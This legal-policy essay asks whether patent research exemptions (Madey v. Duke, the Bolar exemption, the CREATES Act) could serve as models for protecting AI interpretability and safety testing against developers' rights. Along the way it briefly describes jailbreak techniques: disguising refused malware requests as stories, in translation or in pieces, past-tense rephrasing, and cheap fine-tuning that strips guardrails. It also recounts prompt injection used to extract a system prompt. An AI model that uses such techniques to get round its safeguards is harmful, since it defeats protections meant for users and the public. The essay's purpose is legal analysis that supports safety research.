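# Patent research and regulatory-testing exemptions as models for exempting AI safety research

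## What research exemptions do and why AI testing raises the question

A research exemption is a rule that certain research does not infringe an exclusive right, which is a legal right to stop others from doing certain acts, such as making, copying or using a thing. Legislatures wrote most of these rules, and judges made a few. In WIPO's *Exceptions and Limitations to Patent Rights* (2013), a survey by the United Nations agency for intellectual property, 73 national and regional patent systems reported a research exemption in their statutes, and two more countries exempt such research through judge-made law.

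Trained AI models raise a similar problem. The companies that own the most capable models decide who may examine them, and outside researchers want to find out how the models work and whether they are dangerous. Members of the US Congress are drafting stronger protection for the owners. If they succeed, they will have to decide when someone may study a protected model without its owner's permission. Judges and legislatures have argued over the same question for patents since 1813.

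### The patent bargain

A patent is a right that the state grants to an inventor. The American patent office, the USPTO, describes it as the right to stop others from making, using, selling or offering to sell the invention in the United States, or importing it. Anyone who does any of these things without permission infringes the patent, and the owner can sue to stop them and recover damages. The right generally lasts 20 years from the application date, provided the owner pays periodic fees. It does not give the owner permission to use the invention. Someone who patents a better brake for a bicycle that a rival has patented still needs the rival's licence to build the bicycle with that brake.

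A person can infringe a patent by making or using the invention, even without selling anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Scientific Research and the Experimental Use Privilege in Patent Law*, a 2004 briefing for members of Congress, describes a company that wants to study a competitor's patented drug. If the drug is on the market, the company can buy it and test it freely, because the owner's patent rights in each pill end with its first sale (lawyers call this exhaustion). If the drug is not on sale, the company has to synthesise it, and it needs an exemption because the synthesis alone infringes.

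In exchange for this right, the inventor must describe the invention in the patent application fully enough for a person skilled in the field to reproduce it without undue experimentation. Once the patent expires, anyone may use what it describes. The Congressional Research Service gives two economic arguments for this exchange. First, without patents, free riders could copy an invention without bearing any development costs and undersell its inventor, so too few people would invent. Second, those who did invent would often keep their methods as trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It adds nothing to common knowledge and leaves others to repeat the same work. Both arguments are plausible, but as of 2004 no authoritative study had shown that technology advances faster with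 patents than without them.

### Why let others experiment, and why owners object

The governments that answered WIPO gave several reasons for allowing experiments without the patent owner's consent. China's officials wrote that innovation always starts from earlier work, so requiring consent would slow research. Russia's wrote that potential buyers should be able to check that an invention has the properties they want before asking for a licence. Canada's described the exemption as part of the patent bargain, in which inventors who agree to publish their inventions must accept that others will investigate them. Experiments can also produce evidence for challenging a patent that the office should not have granted.

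Of the reasons for a research exemption, public safety is the closest to AI testing. Short argues in *The Political Economy of the Research Exemption in American Patent Law* that an exemption should let patent owners profit from sales without letting them stifle research, including research that helps officials evaluate the health and safety risks of new technology. But safety is a minor theme in the patent debate. WIPO's summary of governments' reasons includes scientific progress, teaching and the timely arrival of generic medicines, but not detecting dangerous inventions.

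Owners reply that experimenters take something valuable and pay nothing for it. Devlin (2009), in *Restricting Experimental Use*, argues their case at length, though he concedes that most academics disagree. He argues that an exemption sets the price of access at zero, which economists regard as necessarily inefficient, and reduces the reward for inventing. A researcher who needs an invention can ask for a licence. Even direct competitors can reach a deal by swapping licences, pooling patents or paying enough, and when an owner seems to refuse out of stubbornness, Devlin thinks the offer was more likely too low. Other opponents of a broad exemption, whose views the Congressional Research Service collected, add that free experiments help competitors design around a patent, which costs the owner sales as well as licence fees.

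How much a patent owner loses from a research exemption depends on who the customers are. South Korea told WIPO that the owner suffers no direct loss as long as no product developed through the experiments reaches the market. That argument is persuasive for a sleeping pill, which patients buy, but much less so for a research tool such as a patented laboratory cell line, which is used mainly for research on other things. Researchers are the market for such a tool, so an exemption covering all of them would leave the owner with almost nobody to charge.

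Devlin's confidence in licences also looks misplaced when researchers are looking for faults. An owner may refuse a licence at any fee the tester could afford, because the owner expects the tester to publish a dangerous defect and not because the offer is low. The people the finding would protect take no part in the negotiation.

### The three patent models

In the United States, nineteenth-century judges created the experimental use defence, which excuses experiments done out of curiosity or to check whether an invention works as described. In 2002, a federal appeals court held in *Madey v. Duke University* that the defence does not cover conduct in keeping with an institution's ordinary business, even if that business is non-profit research. The defence has offered researchers very little protection since then.

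The Bolar exemption is narrower in purpose and far more useful to those it covers. It is named after *Roche v. Bolar*, a 1984 case that a generic drug maker lost. Congress responded the same year with section 271(e)(1) of the Patent Act, which lets a company use a patented drug before the patent expires to produce the information that the drug regulator requires.

European patent statutes commonly exempt research on the invention itself. The agreement that set up Europe's Unified Patent Court has a typical clause, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Between labs and algorithms*, under which a patent owner cannot stop "acts done for experimental purposes relating to the subject matter of the patented invention". Such a clause would cover a laboratory that takes apart a patented microscope to learn how it works. A laboratory that uses the microscope to look at cells would ordinarily need permission,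 because it is doing research with the invention rather than on it.

### What researchers do to a trained model

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A trained model consists of learned numerical parameters, called weights, and the software needed to run them. A training program adjusts the weights, often billions of them, in small steps until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. The weights are not labelled, so a developer who has all of them may still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Unlike a patent specification, which explains to a skilled reader how an invention works, a file of weights reveals very little until someone experiments on the model.

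Outsiders access models in two main ways. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own computers and answers queries over the internet. A researcher who has the weights can run any number of queries and inspect the model itself, as *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) points out in a discussion of privacy tests.

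Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model when it produces an output. Suppose researchers give a model a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, and record the intermediate numbers it computes before each reply. If a pattern in those numbers distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, the researchers can alter the pattern and see whether the replies change. An ordinary customer account does not expose these numbers, so the researchers need a copy of the weights or a developer willing to give them access to the model's internals.

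Safety testing means experiments to find out whether a model can or will behave dangerously, including attempts to make its safeguards fail. One common form is red-teaming, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a systematic search for vulnerabilities and potential for misuse. A red team might ask a model for working malicious software and be refused. The team then puts the same request inside a story, translates it into another language, or splits it into harmless-looking pieces, and records which versions the model answers. This requires only a customer account. A harsher test requires testers to copy and modify the model, retraining it until it stops refusing, to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights.

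Neither kind of research needs to yield a competing product, but distillation does. It means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes someone querying a company's model (the "teacher"), collecting the answers and training a new model (the "student") to imitate them. The student may replace the original for many purposes, even though its maker never saw the original's weights. Stealing the weights is simpler still. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they hold months of engineering work and millions of dollars of computing in compact form, and a competitor who obtains them can serve the model at negligible extra cost. The free-rider argument for patents therefore applies to model weights too.

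American politicians have taken up that argument. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, in April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation, and a House committee advanced a bill to authorise sanctions against those responsible. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on another bill, one of whose sponsors complained that such attacks reward stealing over innovation. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that found much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones, and recommended imposing costs on the extraction.

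A safety tester and a distiller can look alike to a developer, although these measures are not aimed at safety researchers. The April bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, defines a model extraction attack by its purpose, which is to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. It would allow officials to infer that purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on specific capabilities and the coordinated use of several accounts. A red team that sends fifty thousand prompts about malicious software through a dozen accounts shows most of those signs. The bill's sanctions reach only foreign entities, so an American university would have little to fear from them, but it could have reason to worry about a general exclusive right with the same test of purpose.

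Researchers already face obstacles that don't come from new legislation. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside testers comprehensive protection. Companies' terms of service often prohibited the research, and some companies suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. The brief attributes this to fear of exposing defects in the product. The same fear makes a negotiated licence unlikely. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of protection for good-faith testing.

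### The question for a drafter

No statute yet gives developers a special exclusive right in trained models. They rely instead on a mix of other rights, and the House bill reflects this by defining a model's owner as the holder of trade secret, copyright, patent, contractual or other rights sufficient to control access. Some of these rights may be weak. There is no settled precedent on copyright in weights, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers such copyright unlikely because copyright requires a human author. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for stronger legal protection.

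If the law gives developers exclusive rights in trained models, or strengthens their existing rights, what wording would keep interpretability and safety testing lawful without also making distillation lawful?

Even a perfectly worded exemption only protects the researcher from being sued by the owner over certain acts. It does not oblige the owner to hand over the thing the researcher wants to study, and creating that duty requires a separate law. In the United States, from 1984, the Bolar exemption allowed generic drug manufacturers to run their tests during the life of a patent. But they needed samples of the original drug to show that their copy matched it, and some brand-name companies would not sell them any. A bill text from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2019) records that the drug regulator had received significant numbers of inquiries from developers in this position.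 Some brand-name companies said they refused because of the special safety programmes that restrict how risky drugs are distributed.

An early version of the law behind those safety programmes would have required manufacturers to supply enough of a restricted drug for comparison tests, but the final version left the requirement out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices*. Congress imposed the duty in December 2019 through the CREATES Act. The FDA's *Access to Product Samples* explains that a developer can now sue a brand-name company that refuses to sell it samples, and that the court orders the sale if the developer wins.

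Researchers can download the weights of an open-weight model, so they need only protection from lawsuits, but to study a closed model they also need access from its developer. An exemption would protect a red team from liability, but unless the law also restrained the company, it could still close the team's account and refuse to give interpretability researchers the weights. A legislature could not simply apply the CREATES Act to AI, because testing uses up a drug sample, while a copy of a model's weights can be copied without limit and cannot be recovered once it leaks. A developer who cites security as a reason to refuse access therefore has a stronger case than the drug companies had.

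## First step: finding which rights a model test would infringe

A research exemption in a patent statute limits only patent rights. A developer who objects to a test of its model may be able to rely on patents, copyright, trade secret law, a contract with the tester, and anti-circumvention law, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The drafter of an exemption for AI safety research therefore has to start with what testers do and identify which rights each act could violate.

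### What testers do

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how easily someone could make a model write malicious software after its developer has trained it to refuse. The researchers first query a copy hosted by the developer or another company. Most further experiments require the weights, which the researchers copy to their own computers and run. While the model processes a prompt, they read its intermediate numbers, called activations.

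Next they alter the model. Ablation means switching off one component, often by setting its activations to zero, to see which abilities disappear. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations, such as one that accompanies refusals, to see whether the model refuses more often. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, which changes the weights themselves. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites an experiment in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning removed the safety guardrails from a version of ChatGPT. The experimenters used OpenAI's customisation service and never had a copy of the weights.

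The laboratory may also train an auxiliary model on the activations, such as a probe, a simple model that learns to predict whether the main model is about to refuse. The researchers then publish their results and may give other laboratories the probe, the recorded activations or the altered weights so that they can check the work.

Each of these acts could give the developer, or someone else, a claim. Several of the claims in the table are weak or untested.

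| Act | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a hosted copy | Contract with the host | Contract; trade secret, if the prompts draw out hidden material; anti-circumvention law, if they defeat a safeguard |
| Copying the weights | Copyright; licence terms | Trade secret; copyright; contract; anti-circumvention law, if the copier breaks a lock |
| Running the weights | Patents on methods or architectures; licence terms | The same patents; trade secret; contract |
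| Reading activations | Patents, because the model has to run; licence terms | The same patents; trade secret; contract |
| Ablation and steering | Patents; licence terms against removing safeguards | The same patents; trade secret; contract |
| Fine-tuning | Patents; copyright, which covers adapted versions; licence terms against removing safeguards | Through the developer's own service: contract. On a copy of the weights: patents, copyright, trade secret and contract |
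| Training an auxiliary model on activations | Patents; licence terms against improving other models | Patents; trade secret; contract terms against building other models |
| Publishing results | Seldom any | Trade secret, if the results reveal it; confidentiality terms |
| Passing on probes, activations or altered weights | Copyright, for altered weights; licence terms | Trade secret; copyright, for altered weights; contract |

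### Patents and copyright

Model weights alone are unlikely to qualify for an American patent because bare numerical values fall outside the categories of things that can be patented, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). A system or method that embodies a model's architecture may qualify. If such a method is patented, a laboratory that runs the model carries out the method each time the model computes a reply. If a company other than the developer holds a patent on a technique used in an open-weight model, the developer's release of the weights does not give testers that company's permission to use the technique.

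Whether copyright protects model weights is harder to settle. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that it doesn't protect most weights because they lack a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. The user describes the picture, but the machine decides how to carry out the description, so the user is not the author. Henderson and Lemley see training the same way. Developers pick the data and the training method, but an algorithm that starts from random numbers determines the value of each weight. They add that copyright does not cover a procedure or method of operation, and that weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output.

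Developers can fairly reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people cannot read it, and that anyone who downloads a model copies the entire file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any language. They also doubt that weights qualify as a compilation of training data. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and most developers scrape whatever they can find online and filter it automatically. The authorship argument is persuasive for a large model trained on scraped text, but it would be weaker for a small model tuned on examples that the developer's own staff wrote.

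In Europe, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) also finds weights too functional for copyright but suggests the European Union's database right as an alternative. That right protects substantial investment in a collection of data and requires no creativity. However, the EU's Court of Justice has held since 2004 that the investment must go into gathering existing data. Training arguably creates new data, so its cost may not count.

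A model may also contain other people's works, because models sometimes memorise parts of the books, songs or pictures in their training data. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that a memorised work remains a copy even when filters hide it from users, since the weights are stored in a stable file and someone with the right technique can recover the work. If so, everyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy of the work, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out. In *Getty v Stability*, an English court held that a trained model was not a copy of the pictures used to train it (ITLawCo, *Getty v Stability model weights not copies*), but in July 2026 a Munich court treated weights as open to an infringement claim, in a ruling that is not yet final. An exemption from the developer's rights would not protect a laboratory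 from a claim by a songwriter whose lyrics are in the model.

### Trade secrets

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has a strong trade secret claim, but publishing them gives up any secret in them. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* says the weights of the most capable closed models comfortably meet the US federal definition of a trade secret. Lawyers told Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits partly because other intellectual property law protects AI so little.

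Trade secret law forbids only wrongful ways of acquiring, using or disclosing a secret. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over information from former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A laboratory that knowingly accepted leaked weights would be in a much worse position than OpenAI was.

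Reverse engineering, or examining a product to work out how it functions, is lawful under the federal statute. Henderson and Lemley mention outside researchers who used it to recover the exact values of certain layers of a closed model from its outputs. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a harder case. After OpenAI complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with ChatGPT, the law professor Camilla Hrdy wrote in Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) that a major question was whether this was reverse engineering or a trade secret violation.

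A red team that only sends prompts faces little risk from trade secret law as long as it reports behaviour that any customer could observe. Whether replies from a public service can be secret at all is a difficult question, according to Mondaq. Interpretability researchers with access to a closed model's internals face a larger risk, because publishing the model's activations, or a probe trained on them, could disclose part of what the developer keeps secret.

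### Terms of use

Developers fill the gaps in these rights with contracts, and Henderson and Lemley collected examples. Google's Gemini terms forbid users to reverse engineer the service or extract its weights, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has banned all automated tools. Open-weight licences can be restrictive too. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. That ban would cover training a language model to describe Llama's activations in words, but not training a simple probe. For Llama 3.2, Meta prohibited users from intentionally circumventing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research.

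Henderson and Lemley think many of these terms would fail in court. Some users never agree to them. American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refuses to enforce terms that a company merely posts on its website. Meta requires a click before anyone downloads Llama from its official page, but other people re-upload open-weight models to sites that ask for no agreement. A contract binds only the people who made it, so a laboratory that downloads such a copy has promised the developer nothing. The developer could still sue for copyright infringement if the laboratory ignored the licence, but only if copyright protects the weights.

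Even a user who clicked to accept the terms may have a defence. Contract claims arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers. Several federal appeals courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that Genius, which did not own the lyrics, could not use a contract to gain the control over copying that copyright gives an owner. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation, because developers generally claim no ownership of a model's replies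 but try to stop customers from training on them.

In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected a similar attempt by the social network X, which had sued a company for scraping its users' posts. He held that X could not use its standard terms to create a private copyright system over material it did not own. Later rulings have differed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a New York judge found that the Copyright Act preempted an unjust enrichment claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. In March 2026 a court in Alsup's own district held that the Act did not preempt Reddit's claims against Anthropic, including one for breach of contract, and sent the case back to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted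 by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) explains that the court relied largely on Reddit's user agreement and technical safeguards. The Reddit ruling makes it harder to predict that courts will refuse to enforce AI terms, at least in California.

If Henderson and Lemley are right, distillers would gain more than safety testers. They expect courts to strike down bans on building competing models, because these bans restrict competition and most closely resemble copyright. They think narrow terms against harmful uses are more likely to survive, because such terms concern what people do with a model more than whether they copy it. Meta's ban on circumventing safety measures is closer to these terms than to a ban on competition, and a red team has to violate it to do its work.

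Developers of closed models can ban users whatever the courts decide. In 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban people who tried to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. Henderson and Lemley say machine learning researchers tend to take terms seriously even when a court might not enforce them. Such terms can therefore deter honest testers while doing little to stop people with bad intentions.

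Developers might turn to anti-circumvention law instead. Section 1201 of the copyright statute protects locks on copyrighted works, so a developer would have to show that its model contains such a work and that the model's refusals are a lock. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would succeed. Users can get around a refusal by accident, for instance by putting a request in the past tense. A developer who argued that its model stores copyrighted works would also help the writers who are suing it for training on their work. The Copyright Office has said that bypassing guardrails is not circumvention.

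The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, offers developers little more. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that a person with lawful access to a computer does not violate the statute merely by breaking the owner's rules. Getting in with a stolen password is still an offence.

### How a secret model differs from a patented invention

A patent discloses how to reproduce the invention, so a chemist can make the same drug molecule that the patent owner sells. The patent is then the main legal obstacle, and an exemption removes that obstacle.

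AI developers have published a good deal about how they build models, but outsiders can't reproduce a particular model from these descriptions. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations*, point out that Google published the architecture of its PaLM model and OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper, but neither company released the trained weights. Someone with enough computing power could train another model to the same description. But training starts from random values, and they would have different data, so the weights would differ and the model's faults might too. Testing the new model would not show whether the original is safe.

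A trade secret, unlike a patent, has no fixed term. The length of protection matters little for a model that its developer will replace within a year or two. The more important difference is that the public can use an invention once its patent expires, while a developer can withdraw an old model and never release its weights. Regulation may force developers to disclose some information sooner. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction* warns developers that the transparency and documentation duties in the EU's AI Act can undermine secrecy.

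Trade secret law gives researchers more freedom to reverse engineer than patent law does. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes patent infringement as a strict liability offence with few defences. Someone who invents the same thing independently, or learns how it works by taking a product apart, still infringes by making or using it. Trade secret law permits both independent development and reverse engineering. If a legislature gave developers a patent-like right in trained models, testers who can now study a closed model through its replies without violating trade secret law might need an exemption to continue.

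Contracts already restrict the freedom to reverse engineer. According to a summary of her work by the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law, Hrdy argues that developers of closed models combine secrecy with terms of use that limit reverse engineering. Courts disagree about whether to enforce such contracts. Henderson and Lemley see a strong case against letting standard terms take away a freedom that Congress expressly preserved.

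### What a patent-style exemption would leave in place

If Congress created an exclusive right in trained models and added a European-style exemption, a laboratory running an ablation experiment on an open-weight model would have to consider only the licence and other people's rights. The exemption would give almost no help to a laboratory that wanted to run the same experiment on a closed model, because the developer could withhold the weights without relying on the exclusive right.

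That laboratory would have to negotiate for access. Bergemann and his co-authors propose a contract template that shows what an agreement might look like. It grew out of a university team's project to train a negotiating model on data from an online marketplace. In the template, the company owns every model trained on its data, and the weights stay on its servers except under a narrow research licence. The university may evaluate the model and publish its findings, but may not distribute the model. The company has thirty days to check a paper for confidential information and may request a delay of up to ninety days if the work contains something it could patent.

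These terms suit a joint project in which both sides want the model to succeed, but they suit an adversarial test less well because the company still decides whom to admit. Even in the marketplace project, lawyers exchanged drafts for months before the research could begin. A patent-style exemption would give a tester little extra bargaining power in such negotiations, and whoever drafts the exemption would also have to decide whether the resulting contract could override it.

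An exemption from only one right can also fail to protect a tester who already has access, because prompting a hosted model can lead to many different claims. In a 2025 lawsuit, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, accused the Canadian company Pathway Medical of using stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to copy its product. A prompt injection is an input written to make a model disregard its instructions. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the aim was to obtain the system prompt, the hidden instructions that OpenEvidence gives its model. OpenEvidence sued for misappropriation of trade secrets, violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (the source of section 1201), breach of contract and unfair competition.

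Pathway (2025) replied that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret, that the hacking statute does not apply to public websites and that the contract claim was defective. No court decided who was right. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a court might treat such prompting as a breach of duty or as something closer to ordinary reverse engineering.

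Pathway was a competitor, and an exemption for safety testing should not protect a company that does what OpenEvidence alleged Pathway did. But red teams also use prompt injection to learn whether an attacker could take control of a model, and a developer could bring most of the same claims against them. If Congress exempted safety testing from trade secret law alone, the developer could still pursue the other claims. Amending the federal statutes one at a time would still leave contract and unfair competition claims under state law.

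To protect testers, a drafter would have to provide that a person who performs the acts in the table for a permitted purpose is not liable to the developer under any of these rights. Other rights holders, such as the owner of a patented technique or a songwriter whose lyrics the model has memorised, could still sue unless the legislature limited their rights as well.

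## Leaving the exemption to the courts: the American experimental use defence

Congress could create an exclusive right in trained models without addressing research, and leave judges to decide which tests infringe. American patent law works this way. The Patent Act has no general research exemption, so a researcher who uses a patented invention without permission has to rely on the experimental use defence, which began as a judge's passing remark in 1813.

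American lawyers also use "experimental use" for a different rule, as Holzapfel and Sarnoff point out. An inventor who uses an invention publicly too long before applying for a patent can lose the right to one, but the inventor's own trials do not count as public use. The defence concerns other people's experiments on a patented invention.

### The two cases of 1813

The American experimental use defence began with a remark by Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who also heard cases in Massachusetts. Amos Whittemore and his co-owners had sued William Cutter for infringing Whittemore's patent on a machine for making cards, the wire-toothed leather brushes used to comb cotton and wool before spinning. At the first trial, the judge told the jury that an infringer must intend to use the machine for profit. Story defended that instruction in a passage Weschler quotes in *The Informal Experimental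 Use Exception*. He wrote that the legislature could never have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine "merely for philosophical experiments" or to find out whether it produced the effects its inventor described.

The remark was a dictum, meaning that the decision did not depend on it. In 1813 "philosophical" meant scientific, as in "natural philosophy", the usual name for physics. Story was therefore excusing scientists and people who wanted to check an inventor's claims.

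The court granted a new trial. At the retrial, *Whittemore et al. v. Cutter* in the Massachusetts Circuit Court, Story told the jury that if Cutter had built the machine but never used it, the owners had no provable loss and should receive only nominal damages, a token sum that acknowledges the violation of a right. The jury found that Cutter had only made the machine but still set damages at $350, which the court would then treble.

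Story returned to the defence in *Sawin et al. v. Guild*, which the same court decided in October 1813. John Guild, a deputy sheriff, had a court order to collect $567.27 from the owners of a patent on a machine for cutting brad nails. He seized and sold the materials of three of their machines, and they sued him for infringing the patent. Story ruled for the sheriff. He reasoned that if the owners were right, anyone could keep a fortune from creditors by investing it in patented machines, and that a court should not read a statute so literally that it causes public mischief.

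To explain this, Story repeated his earlier rule that making a patented machine infringes only if the maker intends to use it for profit, and not if the maker wants to experiment or to check the inventor's specification. In other words, he added, the maker must intend to deprive the owner of the lawful rewards of the discovery.

Story treated the intent to profit and the patent owner's lost rewards as one test, but either can be present without the other. A company that builds a rival's machine to learn its weaknesses hopes to profit, yet the rival may not lose any sales. The patent owner does lose a customer when a university builds its own copy of an expensive instrument, even if the university isn't seeking profit. Later courts mostly asked about the experimenter's purpose.

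In 1861, according to Weschler, a New York court called it "well settled" that an experiment purely for philosophical taste, curiosity or amusement did not infringe. The court did not mention experiments to check whether a machine worked as described. A few later defendants won with practical experiments. In one 1937 case, a marble manufacturer had briefly run a competitor's patented machinery before starting commercial production, and the court found no infringement because no sale resulted.

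Universities also had a precedent in their favour. In *Ruth v. Stearns-Roger* (1935), a federal judge in Colorado excused a manufacturer that supplied equipment to the Colorado School of Mines, because the school used the equipment for education. Weschler found no other case before *Madey* about experiments by a non-profit educational institution. Many university officials assumed that the defence protected basic science.

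### How a business purpose came to defeat the defence

The phrase "legitimate business", which courts later used to deny universities the defence, comes from *Pitcairn v. United States* (1976). The federal government had used patented helicopter rotor structures and control systems without permission, and argued that it was testing them. The Court of Claims rejected this argument because testing a helicopter's lifting ability was in keeping with the "legitimate business" of the agency that used it. Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982 to hear nearly all patent appeals, and the new court treated *Pitcairn* as binding.

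The Federal Circuit considered the defence two years later, in *Roche v. Bolar*. Roche held the patent on flurazepam hydrochloride, the active ingredient of the sleeping pill Dalmane. Bolar wanted to sell a generic version and planned to run the tests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required. It obtained five kilograms of the compound from abroad before the patent expired, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Roche Products, Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co., Inc.* According to the opinion, as reprinted by MIT OpenCourseWare, Bolar argued that the traditional defence, read liberally, covered its tests, and that if it did not, the public interest in generic drugs justified a new exception.

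In *Roche Products, Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co., Inc.* (1984), the Federal Circuit reversed a New York trial judge's finding of no infringement. According to *Roche Products Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co.*, a case summary by the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD), the court reasoned that an experiment done out of curiosity or for amusement does not harm the patent owner's interests, because it affects only the experimenter's knowledge or enjoyment, while an experiment that adapts the invention to the experimenter's business does. The court would not excuse Bolar's tests as scientific inquiry because they had "definite, cognizable, and not insubstantial commercial purposes". Congress reversed the result for drug tests within months but did not change the defence itself.

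Unlike the experimenter in *Roche*, who wanted to sell the patented drug, the experimenter in the Federal Circuit's *Embrex, Inc. v. Service Engineering Corp.* (2000) was trying to stay outside the patent. Embrex had an exclusive licence for a method of vaccinating chickens before they hatch, by injecting the egg in the last quarter of incubation. The patent covered injections into two regions of the egg, the amnion and the yolk sac. Service Engineering, which had already settled one infringement suit with Embrex, wanted to build a machine that would inject a different region. It hired two scientists, including a University of Delaware professor, to find out whether this was practical. They injected some eggs with ink to see where the needle went and others with vaccine to see whether it worked. Most of the professor's injections went too deep and reached the regions the patent covered.

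Meanwhile the company was seeking orders for its machine. It argued in court that the tests were scientific experiments and had not led to any sales. The judges held that the tests' main purpose was to show customers that the machine worked, and that the lack of sales did not excuse the infringement.

A jury had awarded Embrex $500,000 for lost sales. The appeals court held that offering to sell a machine does not infringe a patent on a method, so the tests were the only infringement. It cancelled the award because nobody had shown that the tests cost Embrex any profit, and it sent the case back for the trial court to set a reasonable royalty. But it upheld the finding that Service Engineering had infringed wilfully and the award of Embrex's legal fees.

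Judge Randall Rader agreed with the outcome and wanted to abolish the defence. He wrote that the Patent Act forbids unauthorised "use" and makes no exception for small or scientific uses. The Supreme Court had said in 1997 that intent is irrelevant to infringement, but a defence for experiments depends on what the experimenter intends. If an infringement is trivial or wholly non-commercial, a court can instead award little or nothing in damages.

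### Madey v. Duke University

John Madey ran a successful laser research programme at Stanford University in the 1980s. He specialised in the free-electron laser, which produces intense light by sending a beam of fast electrons past a row of magnets. He personally owned two patents covering some of the laboratory's equipment, one on an electron gun and the other on a type of free-electron laser. Duke University, a private university in North Carolina, recruited him in 1988. His laboratory moved there in 1989, and Duke had to extend its physics building to house it.

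Madey directed the laboratory for almost a decade before he and Duke fell out. Duke said he managed it badly. Madey said Duke wanted to use the equipment for research outside the terms of its government funding, and tried to get rid of him when he objected. Duke removed him as director in 1997, and he resigned the next year. Duke kept running some of the equipment, so Madey sued for patent infringement.

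The trial judge ruled for Duke in 2001. He held that the defence covered uses "solely for research, academic or experimental purposes", and that Madey had to prove Duke's use fell outside it. Madey argued that Duke was in the business of winning grants and developing commercial applications from its research. He pointed to an hourly fee that the laboratory had set for industrial users but not yet charged, and to a statement of interest in corporate partnerships on its website. The judge called this evidence speculation and gave more weight to a statement in Duke's patent policy that it was dedicated to teaching, research and the expansion of knowledge, and did not do research principally to develop patents.

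In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit found two errors in that ruling. The first was that the trial judge had put the burden of proof on the patent owner, who had to show the absence of an experimental purpose to establish infringement. The appeals court held that the owner need only show that the defendant made or used the invention. The defendant must then prove that the defence applies. Placing this burden on the defendant is sensible because the defendant knows why it ran the experiment and has the records. It also means that an experimenter with thin or ambiguous evidence loses.

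The judge's second error was to define the defence far too broadly. The appeals court limited it to acts done solely "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The defence does not cover any use that is at all commercial, or any act in keeping with the user's legitimate business, whether or not money is involved. The trial judge had given too much weight to Duke's non-profit status and should have asked what business Duke was in.

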